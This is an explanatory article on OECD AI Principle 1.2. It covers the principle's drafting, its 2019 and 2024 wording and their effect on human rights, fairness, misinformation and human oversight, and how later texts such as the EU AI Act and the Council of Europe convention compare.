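# OECD AI Principle 1.2: human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy

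## The 2019 principle: who wrote it and what it asks

Under OECD AI Principle 1.2, those who build and run artificial intelligence should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The three-sentence principle is part of the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which the OECD Council adopted in May 2019. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a body in which governments compare policies and agree on common standards, and it had 36 member countries at the time. Ambassadors from those countries and the European Commission make up the Council, its highest organ, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), a handbook for its network of AI experts. Principle 1.2 was first headed "Human-centred values and fairness"; the OECD lengthened both the heading and the text in May 2024.

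### What a Recommendation does

The OECD Council's Decisions bind every member that does not abstain, but its Recommendations are not binding. By custom, a Recommendation still carries "great moral force", according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD expects Adherents, which are the states that have signed up and need not be OECD members, to "do their utmost" to carry it out in full. A member that does not intend to do so usually abstains, although no rule requires it to. All 36 members signed up to the AI Recommendation. No court hears complaints under it and no penalty follows a breach, but the Council instructed its digital policy committee to monitor what Adherents do and to report back within five years.

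Section 1 of the Recommendation contains five values-based principles: inclusive growth and well-being (1.1), human-centred values and fairness (1.2), transparency and explainability (1.3), robustness, security and safety (1.4), and accountability (1.5). Section 2 makes five recommendations to governments, on research funding, a digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation. The Council stressed that the principles are complementary. This matters for 1.2 because some provisions one might expect in a human rights clause are in other principles. A person's chance to challenge the outcome of an AI system is in 1.3, and the management of bias as a risk is in 1.4.

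### From the expert group to the Council

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an informal expert group to scope the principles. National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most of its more than 50 members, according to *Artificial Intelligence AI the OECD starts discussing general and policy principles*, a notice by the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC). The chair was Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister who also chaired the digital policy committee. The OECD list of participants includes officials from the US State Department and the European Commission, staff of IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI, two trade union representatives, and privacy advocates such as Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). It includes two members from Russia and none from China.

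The group met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai that February. Susumu Hirano, a Japanese member, told a government council in Tokyo that the group's job was to work out wording (Japan's Cabinet Office, *第７回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018)). A month later his colleague Osamu Sudoh described the November session to the same council. He said the experts had talked for eight or nine hours in all and had discussed in detail the definitions of concepts such as human-centred values, well-being, transparency, fairness and accountability. They had also discussed principles for policy-makers, risk management and bias. Sudoh added that the United States had shown little enthusiasm for a recommendation at the first meeting but was actively co-operating by the second (Japan's Cabinet Office, *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018)).

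Sudoh lists fairness separately from human-centred values, whereas the adopted text puts both under one heading. It is unclear when they were merged or at whose request. *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, the OECD paper on the group's deliberations, presents a definition of an AI system and a framework for its lifecycle. No earlier draft wording of 1.2 has turned up.

The OECD's secretariat then wrote a draft from the group's report and asked governments for comments before a special committee meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The committee wrote only general points into the principles and left concrete measures for its meetings in July and November, according to slides from that month by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *事務局説明資料* (2019). The delegates approved the text at about 4 p.m. on 15 March, according to the World Privacy Forum's *OECD draft Council Recommendation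 of AI is now final* (2019). Ministers adopted it on 22 May. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania adopted it alongside the 36 OECD members, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

### The text, clause by clause

Paragraph (a) begins, "AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". An AI actor is anyone with an active role in the AI system lifecycle, which runs from planning and data collection to operation and retirement. The term includes organisations that only deploy a system, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is an AI actor, as is the tool's developer. The patient is only a "stakeholder", the Recommendation's word for anyone involved in or affected by AI.

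Adherents have made a political commitment to promote and implement the principles. The Council also "calls on" AI actors to do the same according to their roles, but no company signed anything, and in practice 1.2 will affect a company mainly through how its own government applies it.

Under the principle, AI actors "should" respect human rights. The instrument binds no state, so it can hardly bind a firm, and where national law already protects a right, the firm's duty comes from that law. "Respect" is also the least demanding of the verbs that human rights lawyers use. It means not violating a right, and does not include protecting people from violations by others. UNI Global Union, an international union federation, reported that trade unions welcomed the principles in 2019 as containing "obligations to all AI actors", which is a generous reading.

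The principle then lists examples. Several protect the individual: freedom, dignity, autonomy, and privacy, including the protection of personal data. Others concern how society treats different people, namely equality, non-discrimination, fairness, diversity and social justice. The last item is "internationally recognised labour rights". The word "include" before the list leaves it open to additions. The Recommendation defines five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actor", but none of the values. Some of them are defined elsewhere. The preamble cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the OECD's own privacy guidelines, and readers can look up which labour rights are internationally recognised. Fairness, social justice and democratic values have no such definitions. Fairness may mean treating everyone by the same rule, making errors equally often for each group, or correcting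 an existing disadvantage. Governments that signed the text contest elections at home over what social justice requires. The list also does not rank the values, so it gives no guidance when two of them conflict.

Under paragraph (b), AI actors should put in place "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination". Human determination is the 2019 term for leaving a decision with a person. "Such as" makes it an example, so an AI actor could in principle choose other safeguards. "Capacity" suggests that a person must be able to step in, but need not decide each case.

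The safeguards should be "appropriate to the context". This is sensible, since a film recommender and a parole system need different controls, but the text includes no test for appropriateness and names nobody to apply one, so the AI actor must initially decide. A test was feasible. Japan's communications ministry was drafting its own guidelines for AI users in the same month, and in its slides it proposed criteria for when a human should intervene: the rights at stake and the wishes of the people concerned, the reliability of the system compared with that of a person, the time available, and the skill expected of the user.

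The safeguards should also be "consistent with the state of art", a phrase that can support stricter or looser expectations. As techniques for detecting bias improve, an old safeguard may no longer be good enough. But a supplier may also argue that nobody can expect a safeguard where no reliable technique exists. The Recommendation does not settle whether an AI actor should then hold the system back. The grammar favours the stricter view in one respect, because both qualifiers attach to the safeguards in paragraph (b), while the call in paragraph (a) to respect human rights has no qualifier.

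### The official rationale

In a short explanation published beside the principle, the OECD warns that AI may infringe human rights "deliberately or accidently" and recommends "values-alignment", by which it means designing systems with appropriate safeguards, including human intervention and oversight. This sense of the word is closer to good product governance than to what AI researchers call "alignment", the technical problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend.

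The rationale then names instruments that the text of 1.2 does not mention. A human rights impact assessment is a structured study, ideally made before deployment, of how a system may affect people's rights. Human rights due diligence is the continuing version, in which a company looks for harms in its operations and supply chain and deals with them. The rationale also lists codes of ethical conduct, quality labels and certifications. It explains human determination as a "human in the loop", which normally means that a person takes part in the decision and is therefore somewhat stronger than "capacity". These additions make the principle easier to picture but no firmer, because the rationale only "acknowledges the role" of these measures, and a company has to do far less for a label or a code of conduct than for an impact assessment.

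### A welfare agency's risk score

Suppose a welfare agency buys software that scores benefit claims by how likely they are to be wrong, and its investigators start with the highest scores. The agency and its supplier are both AI actors. For the supplier, respecting non-discrimination would include examining the old case files used to train the model. If investigators used to concentrate on one neighbourhood, the files will show more fraud there even if there wasn't more. Once the system is running, the agency would have to monitor which claimants get high scores, prevent their data from being used for other purposes, and let investigators disregard a high score. Under the OECD's rationale, an impact assessment before launch would be a natural step.

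So far 1.2 is a reasonable guide, but it doesn't settle harder questions, and fairness is the clearest example. Suppose groups A and B each submit 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong in group A and 50 in group B, and the agency has enough staff for 150 investigations. A perfect score would pick out exactly the 150 wrong claims. Nobody with a correct claim would face an investigation, but people in group A would face one twice as often as people in group B. If the agency instead investigates 75 claims in each group, the rates match, but it misses 25 wrong claims in group A and investigates 25 people in group B whose claims are correct. One can defend either policy as fair or equal, and 1.2 has no rule for choosing between them. Real scores are also sometimes wrong, which raises the question of whether mistakes affecting some people matter more than mistakes affecting others.

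Privacy and non-discrimination, both listed in 1.2, can also conflict. A model that isn't given a claimant's race may still infer it from a proxy such as a postcode. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019), a book that draws on the expert group's work, the only way to detect such proxies is to collect the sensitive data as well. The agency must then either hold data on race or leave a possible bias undetected.

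The agency can point out that an official, never the software, decides whether to stop a benefit. But a claimant who waits months for money during an investigation may feel that the decision that counted was the selection for investigation, which no person made. Even an investigator with full power to overrule the score may stop using that power. In its slides, the Japanese ministry anticipates the problem of a human reviewer who can no longer be expected to disagree with the machine, and suggests checklists that set out what the person has to judge. Principle 1.2 contains nothing that specific, and it does not establish whether the agency may score claimants at all or where a claimant could complain of a breach.

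### Vague by choice

Civil society groups had wanted something stricter. In October 2018 the Public Voice, a coalition that EPIC set up, published the *Universal Guidelines for AI*. Its twelve points include bans on secret profiling and on governments giving people a single general score, according to slides by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (*国内外の動向及び国際的な議論の動向*, 2019). Rotenberg, EPIC's president, sat in the expert group, and in March 2019 he urged the OECD to adopt a "bold" framework, according to EPIC (2019). Neither ban is in Principle 1.2. When the principles came out, EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* repeated his call for democratic countries to establish "red lines" for certain uses. The welfare example supports the concern behind that call. A principle that leaves its values undefined and prohibits nothing rules out hardly any specific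 system, and an agency can sincerely claim to follow it under quite different policies.

The OECD has since written due diligence guidance to help companies carry out the AI principles, but the unions said it also lacked detail. TUAC's *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* calls the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information" and says it lacks concrete recommendations on specific risks.

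The defence of the principle's loose wording is that agreement required it, and that the drafters knew this. The OECD said it wanted a standard "sufficiently flexible to stand the test of time", and the committee deliberately postponed concrete measures. Within a year of the decision to form an expert group, 42 governments had backed a text, including the United States, which was sceptical at first. Non-binding texts can also shape binding law later. The Disruptive Competition Project, an industry association's blog, points to the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which were not binding either and now underlie many privacy laws. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because those guidelines contained rules that legislators could copy, such as the rule that whoever collects personal data should specify the purpose no later than the moment of collection. Principle 1.2 contains nothing so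 ready for use. Its flexibility explains well why so many governments agreed to it, but is a weaker reason to think that the agreement constrains them.

### The G20 adopts the same words

Less than three weeks after the OECD vote, the G20 group of major economies agreed on AI principles based on the OECD's. Its trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. AI was on the G20's agenda for the first time, The Japan Times reported as the talks opened, and it was uncertain whether the ministers would agree on the OECD's principles, since China and Russia belong to the G20 and had not signed them. In their statement (G20, 2019), the ministers promised a human-centred approach to AI and attached a set of principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation", which they described as non-binding.

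The text of 1.2 in that annex, the *G20 AI Principles*, differs from the OECD's only in its American spelling. The G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles but only "takes note" of the recommendations to governments. The difference in wording was evidently deliberate, which suggests that the support was more than a courtesy. The G20's leaders welcomed the principles at their summit in Osaka at the end of the month.

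China and Russia thus backed a call for AI to respect human rights and democratic values. This can be read as a wider consensus than the OECD could have reached alone, and one of some practical use, because critics of either government can now cite words it accepted. It can also be read as a sign that the words were loose enough for anyone to accept. *America and its economic allies have announced five "democratic" principles for AI*, a news report from May 2019, had said that the principles seemed to contrast with China's use of face recognition and its surveillance of ethnic minorities, neither of which the G20 statement mentions.

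The annex supports the more sceptical conclusion. It reproduces the principles without the OECD's definitions or preamble, so even "human rights" loses its reference to the Universal Declaration in the G20 version. Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, had described this effect six months earlier, when the council in Tokyo was debating how to phrase the human rights clause of Japan's own AI principles. He observed that if the text said only "fundamental human rights", each reader could fill in the content and there would be less to quarrel over. The drawback was that some state might count the preservation of national unity among those rights, and he added that such a state would be unlikely to object in public.

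## The 2024 revision: misinformation, misuse and human oversight

OECD ministers revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024. ChatGPT, released a year and a half earlier, had made the public familiar with generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video. The Council had already adjusted the definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers such systems. The wider revision followed a report to the Council on the Recommendation's first five years, in which the OECD (2024) judged the text "fit for purpose overall" but proposed changes to most of the principles. Principle 1.2 got a new heading, a sentence on false content and its first list of risks.

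### The two texts compared

| Part of 1.2 | 2019 | 2024 | Reason in the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Human-centred values and fairness" | Names the rule of law, human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy | The heading should match the text, and privacy had become a leading concern |
| "Human-centred" | In the heading only | In paragraph (a), beside democratic values | None |
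| List of values | Begins with freedom, dignity and autonomy | Begins with non-discrimination and equality; autonomy becomes "autonomy of individuals" | None |
| False content | Absent | "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI", with respect for freedom of expression and other rights | Realistic synthetic content can distort public debate and threaten democratic processes |
| Example of a safeguard | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" | A response to misuse; no reason for dropping the old term |
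| Risks for safeguards to cover | None | Use outside the intended purpose, intentional misuse, unintentional misuse | People can repurpose, exploit or mishandle AI systems |

Neither the new heading nor the new order of the values adds a duty. Everything in the heading was already in the body of the principle, and the list still does not rank the values. The phrase "autonomy of individuals" removes an ambiguity, because the Recommendation's definition of an AI system also uses "autonomy" to mean a property of machines.

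The sentence on false content changes more. Respect requires only restraint, whereas addressing misinformation requires an AI actor to do something, often about content that other people made. The drafters nevertheless put this new task in paragraph (a), as part of what respect "includes", so the qualifiers in paragraph (b) do not apply to it. The text leaves open what counts as "addressing". A company could label a false claim, publish a correction, show the claim to fewer people or delete it, and these affect the speaker very differently.

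Replacing "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" has mixed effects. The new phrase is wider, because oversight includes supervising and correcting a system, and agency covers people's ability to make up their own minds. But a benefit claimant could cite the 2019 text to argue that a person should make the decision. Under the 2024 text, a benefits office might point to a supervisor who reviews the software's error rate once a month. The revision also kept the words "such as", so human agency and oversight is still only an example of a safeguard.

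### The OECD's reasons and the survey behind them

The OECD added privacy to the heading because it had identified privacy as one of the main risks of generative AI. Its 2024 report adds that G7 and OECD members gave privacy similar priority, as did the EU in its proposed AI Act and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its guidance on AI risk.

The welfare agency's risk score can illustrate the three situations the report describes under misuse. If the police use the scores to decide whom to stop in the street, they use the system outside its intended purpose. An official who enters false data to get a neighbour investigated misuses it intentionally. An investigator who takes a score of 80 to mean an 80% chance of fraud, when it only places the claim in a ranking, misuses it unintentionally. The report makes these categories less clear by attributing unintentional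 misuse partly to "technical failures", which are hardly uses of a system. The categories also fit general-purpose models poorly, because a chatbot that drafts letters, writes software and gives dietary advice has no single intended purpose.

The report proposed "robust" mechanisms against these risks. The adopted text omits the adjective.

The OECD also relied on the views of Adherents, but its evidence for these is thin. In December 2023 it sent a questionnaire to the national delegates on its AI working party, with some questions taken from an earlier G7 survey. In one question, respondents chose from a prepared list the five greatest risks that generative AI posed to national and regional goals. According to the OECD, "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, and most also picked bias and discrimination, and safety. But the note under the chart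 gives the number of respondents as seven. There were 46 Adherents at the time, and 17 of them answered the matching question about opportunities. Unless the seven is a misprint, "most Adherents" could mean four governments. To justify the misinformation clause, the OECD cites a chart that is not in the report, though it presumably meant this one.

Concern about disinformation may well have been widespread, though the survey cannot establish this. The G7 had made disinformation a priority for generative AI. In their written answers to the survey, several governments doubted that the principles were enough to deal with AI's risks and thought that regulation or other measures would have to supplement them.

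### Overriding systems and protecting information

The OECD made two further additions to Principle 1.4 (robustness, security and safety), and 1.2 is hard to apply without them. They replaced paragraphs on traceability and risk management, which the OECD moved to 1.5.

Paragraph 1.4(b) calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or decommission safely any system that risks causing undue harm or "exhibit[s] undesired behaviour". The OECD proposed this in light of discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the AI safety summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The paragraph concerns control over the system itself, while 1.2(b) is mostly about people's control over how a system is used. An investigator who sets aside one risk score exercises oversight under 1.2. If the scores single out one neighbourhood without good reason, the agency needs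 the power in 1.4(b) to retrain the model or retire it. Because decommissioning should be safe, an agency that no longer has staff who can sort claims by hand cannot simply switch the software off. In its summary of the revision, the OECD describes these interventions as happening "by human interaction", but the paragraph doesn't include those words, so an automatic cut-off could presumably qualify.

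Paragraph 1.4(c) calls for mechanisms to "bolster information integrity", again with respect for freedom of expression. The 2024 report links information integrity to people's ability to obtain accurate, evidence-based and plural sources. The paragraph overlaps with the misinformation sentence in 1.2, but it applies only "where technically feasible" and doesn't specify who should build the mechanisms. The sentence in 1.2 is addressed to AI actors and has no exception for feasibility. A company without a reliable way to detect synthetic audio would therefore have an excuse under 1.4(c) but would still have to do something under 1.2, even if it only warned its users. The Council wants the principles read as a whole, which makes it difficult to use the exception in 1.4(c) to cancel the duty in 1.2, though a company's lawyers may still argue for this.

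### A cloned voice before an election

Suppose a company sells a tool that copies a person's voice from a minute of recorded speech. Its intended customers are audiobook publishers and patients losing the ability to speak. Three days before an election, a user uploads an interview with a candidate and generates a message in which she appears to tell supporters that voting has moved to the following week. The user sends it to thousands of phones.

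Under the 2019 text, the company should respect democratic values as well as the candidate's dignity and privacy, and it should have appropriate safeguards. That is enough to criticise a company that took no precautions. But the one safeguard in the text, capacity for human determination, does not help, because a human did determine what the tool produced. Principle 1.4 already covered foreseeable misuse in 2019, though only in connection with unreasonable safety risks, and a false voting date injures nobody. The company could have replied with some force that the fraud was the user's doing. (The user is an AI actor as well, but someone who forges a candidate's voice is unlikely to consult the OECD.)

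That reply is much weaker under the 2024 text. The forgery is an intentional misuse, which safeguards should address. The company could require the speaker to read out a random sentence before the tool copies a voice, put an inaudible watermark in the output, or have staff check requests that involve candidates. Under 1.4(b), it should also be able to disable the cloned voice once it learns of the fraud. But it cannot recall the recordings, and if it had published the model for anyone to download, it could not disable the voice either. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves open whether it should have published the model in that case.

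The company's one remaining textual argument is that the new sentence in 1.2 covers misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI", whereas its tool created the message and a person and a phone network spread it. The stated reasons for the clause count against such a narrow reading, because the OECD was worried about both the creation and the spread of synthetic content.

The harder problem is that a comedian may use the same tool to mock the candidate, and the candidate may use it to address voters in a language she does not speak. If the company blocks all politicians' voices, it stops the satire along with the fraud. Consent checks would allow the candidate's use but still block the comedian's. Under the proviso on freedom of expression, the company should count the lost satire as a harm, but 1.2 gives no guidance on how much harm is acceptable.

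### Does the misinformation clause invite censorship?

The clause is worrying because it encourages companies to act against false content without defining what counts as false. A cautious company may remove lawful speech, and a government that dislikes a story can call it disinformation and cite an international standard when it pressures the company. The Adherents include Egypt, where the press is heavily restricted.

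However, the proviso is in the same sentence as the duty and refers to rights under "applicable international law". That law lets governments restrict speech only through legislation and only where necessary for a recognised purpose, such as protecting the rights of others. Falsehood alone is not such a purpose, so a government that invokes 1.2 to suppress a story just because it is false is ignoring the proviso. The proviso is less useful against companies, because human rights treaties bind states, and a platform that deletes a lawful post on its own initiative does not usually breach them.

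Seven months later, on 17 December, the OECD adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2024), which defines both terms for its own purposes. Disinformation is "verifiably false, manipulated, or misleading content" that someone knowingly creates or shares in order to deceive, manipulate or do harm. Misinformation is false or misleading information that someone shares unknowingly. These definitions do not formally apply to the AI Recommendation, and deciding whether content is "misleading" still takes judgment, but they are an obvious starting point for AI actors interpreting Principle 1.2.

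In the preamble of the December text, the Council partly concedes the critics' point. It acknowledges that "disinformation" is difficult to define and that laws against legal but harmful content may "unduly limit" free expression. The draft that the OECD (2024) circulated in November had only "limit". Adding "unduly" is defensible because international law permits some limits, but it softens the warning. The OECD (2024) took public comments on the draft from 8 to 28 November, including one from the Centre for Law and Democracy, a free-expression group. In its *Note on OECD Draft Recommendation on Information Integrity* (2024), the group welcomed the draft as an "important early official attempt" to set standards and sought closer alignment with international rules on expression and the right to information.

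The December text is much more specific than 1.2. It asks governments to report publicly on their own requests to remove content, which is a more practical defence against censorship than a general proviso. It also limits its purpose to countries with democratic governance and freedom of expression, which the AI Recommendation does not do. For cases like the cloned voice, it recommends that platforms work with AI providers to mark the origin of AI-generated content, particularly in elections, and detect disinformation meant to stop people from voting. But it also lists content removal and downranking among the ways platforms might respond to disinformation, which gives some support to critics who feared that "addressing" would come to mean "suppressing".

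The United States has since moved the other way. On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a section on protecting free speech and "American values". The plan, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI risk framework. The stated aim is to keep government policy from interfering with free expression in AI systems. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST has posted a notice that it is revising the framework.

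The instruction concerns a domestic document and does not end American adherence to the Recommendation. But the government of the country with the leading AI companies is rejecting, in its own guidance, a term in 1.2 that those companies are meant to act on. The disagreement is more about vocabulary than conduct. The same plan treats malicious deepfakes as a growing threat to individuals, institutions and the courts, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary. It also has NIST's AI centre test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, according to the AGORA copy. Testing a chatbot for state propaganda is fairly close to addressing disinformation amplified by AI. The plan would also have federal agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective". Officials would then have to judge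 what is objective, which should trouble anyone who objects to officials judging what is misinformation.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The change to "human agency and oversight" was less controversial, but it rests on the testable assumption that people who can correct an AI system will do so when it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got 20% right, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 45%. Because the researchers chose the errors, the result does not depend on how good AI was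 in 2023. The radiologists were specialists working in their own field, free to disagree with every suggestion, and they had what 1.2 calls the capacity for oversight. They mostly did not use it, although they might have been more careful with real patients.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate. As AI systems improve, a reviewer who checks every case may therefore overrule more good decisions than bad ones.

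Oversight still has a purpose. An average over many cases is a poor guide to rare, disastrous errors, and a claimant who wants to contest a decision needs a person to hear the objection, even if that person is less accurate than the software. But appointing a reviewer is weak evidence that the safeguard works. The welfare agency could test it by adding a few claims with deliberately wrong scores to its investigators' files each month and counting how many they catch, though nothing in 1.2 requires the agency to check.

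## What later legal instruments took from the principle

Lawmakers have borrowed the Recommendation's definition of an AI system more than any other part of it, but that definition is not in Principle 1.2. The OECD lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those using the definition in laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance. A legislature can adopt it without accepting any of Principle 1.2, because it determines only which systems a text covers.

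The G20 AI Principles, which reproduced Principle 1.2 within weeks, are still the clearest copy of it. Its wider influence is easy to overstate, because almost every later text on AI and human rights sounds like it. The best evidence of influence is repeated wording too distinctive to be a coincidence. When drafters name 1.2 as a source, that shows they knew it but not what they used from it. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because two texts that protect dignity and privacy may both descend from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

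### The definition of an AI system

Under the OECD's definition, revised in November 2023, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions, recommendations, predictions or content. Inference separates AI from software that follows rules a person wrote. A program that rejects every benefit claim from people with incomes above a fixed limit is not AI in this sense, but one that has learned from old case files which claims look suspicious is.

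The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, copied the OECD's definition almost unchanged into Article 2 of its Framework Convention. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) fully credits the OECD for the definition, praises its work and says that shared terms make it easier for countries to co-operate. It also says the OECD inspired its list of lifecycle stages, from planning to retirement.

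Article 3 of the EU's AI Act uses the same core wording to define an AI system. Recital 12, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons, does not name the OECD and refers only to the work of "international organisations". The OECD also borrowed from the EU. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act listed "content" among the outputs of an AI system more than two years before the OECD added that word to its own definition.

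### UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, is voluntary, like the OECD's. It gives no single definition of AI, on the ground that any definition would have to change with the technology.

The UNESCO text has a heading called "Human oversight and determination", which repeats the OECD's unusual word from 2019. Its provisions are much stricter than 1.2, where human determination was only an example. A person should make the final determination wherever a decision is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death. People may hand control to an AI system in limited contexts because it works better, but legal and ethical responsibility must stay with a person or an existing legal entity. The text is also more useful than 1.2 to someone like a benefit claimant, because it says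 that people whose rights a decision affects should be able to put their case to a designated member of staff with the power to correct it.

UNESCO may have taken the idea from the Public Voice coalition's Universal Guidelines for AI rather than from the OECD. The guidelines are older than both texts, and their right to "a final determination made by a person" is closer to UNESCO's wording than the OECD's is. Both UNESCO and the guidelines reject AI for social scoring, and UNESCO also rejects it for mass surveillance. Marc Rotenberg, the coalition's leading figure, also sat in the OECD's expert group, so the same campaigners could have brought the phrase to both organisations. On this evidence, UNESCO's passage resembles 1.2 but cannot be shown to derive from it.

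UNESCO's Recommendation copies wording from the OECD's advice to governments, but its passages on rights, fairness and oversight contain no comparable overlap with Principle 1.2. In 2019 the OECD suggested that governments promote data trusts and similar arrangements "to support the safe, fair, legal and ethical sharing of data". The same eleven words appear in UNESCO's section on data policy, and a paragraph on digital ecosystems follows the OECD's nearly as closely. UNESCO's preamble mentions frameworks by other intergovernmental organisations without naming any.

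UNESCO's member states also accepted that the values on their list may conflict, a problem that the OECD left open. They agreed that any limit on a human right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate, a test that comes from human rights law. Under this test, the welfare agency would have to justify its choice of which groups to investigate more often, though the test would not determine that choice.

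### The EU AI Act

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules at a time when most AI initiatives were ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two of its articles cover much the same ground as 1.2(b) and the OECD's published rationale.

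Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight that are far more exact than the principle's "capacity for human agency and oversight". It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, hiring, credit and public benefits. The supplier must design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively while it is in use. That person must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine that Dratsch and colleagues measured in radiologists. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

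Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before certain high-risk systems go into use. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify a market surveillance authority of the results. The OECD's rationale for Principle 1.2 lists such an assessment as one option among several.

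Recitals 7 and 27 cite a different source, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published on 8 April 2019. Recital 27 lists the group's seven principles, beginning with "human agency and oversight". Under that heading, the experts had called for a fundamental rights impact assessment before development wherever a system put such rights at risk. Both articles therefore have an acknowledged source within the EU that used nearly the same terms. However, the Commission's 2021 proposal included human oversight but not the impact assessment, which the European Parliament added during the negotiations.

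The EU's experts and the OECD could have influenced each other. OECD delegates approved the text of 1.2 three weeks before the EU guidelines came out, but the EU group had published a draft with a requirement on human oversight in December 2018, and Commission officials sat in the OECD's expert group.

Judging only by acknowledged sources, the AI Act's influence on the principle is clearer than the reverse. The OECD acknowledged the proposed Act as a reason for adding privacy to the heading of 1.2. In 2024 it also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", the exact phrase that the EU's experts had used five years earlier. The OECD did not explain that choice, so the match is striking but does not establish that it borrowed the phrase.

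For the welfare agency, the two texts differ greatly on paper. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The agency's lawyers might argue that a score which only selects claims for investigation does none of these things. If that argument failed, the agency would have to complete an assessment and assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to December 2027.

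### The Framework Convention and the clauses of 1.2

The Framework Convention is the first treaty among these instruments. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024, two weeks after the OECD revised Principle 1.2, and opened it for signature that September. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the negotiations, as did OECD representatives.

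| Article | Subject | Closest words in 1.2 | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Human rights obligations under international and domestic law | "human rights" | Resemblance |
| 5 | Democratic institutions and processes, the rule of law, people's ability to form opinions freely | "the rule of law", democratic values; since 2024, misinformation and disinformation | Resemblance |
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | "dignity, autonomy of individuals" | Resemblance |
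| 8 | Transparency and oversight | "human agency and oversight" (transparency is in 1.3) | A footnote connects human oversight with "human determination and human agency" but does not name the OECD |
| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | "non-discrimination and equality", fairness, social justice | Resemblance |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data | "privacy and data protection" | Resemblance |

These six articles closely match 1.2, but the explanatory report does not show that the Convention turned 1.2 into law. It lists the OECD Recommendation as one of seven sets of instruments that the negotiators took into account, along with UNESCO's Recommendation and the AI Act. It does not trace any of the six articles to 1.2. For equality and privacy, the Council of Europe instead cites human rights treaties, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which are obvious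 sources for such a list. The Convention also has no article on labour rights, which 1.2 includes.

The 2024 wording of 1.2 is very unlikely to have shaped the Council of Europe's treaty, because the treaty's explanatory report cites the Recommendation as adopted in 2019. Under Article 5 of the treaty, governments might act against misinformation and disinformation to protect people's ability to form opinions. The OECD and the Council of Europe probably decided to address this problem separately, in a year when many governments were worried about it.

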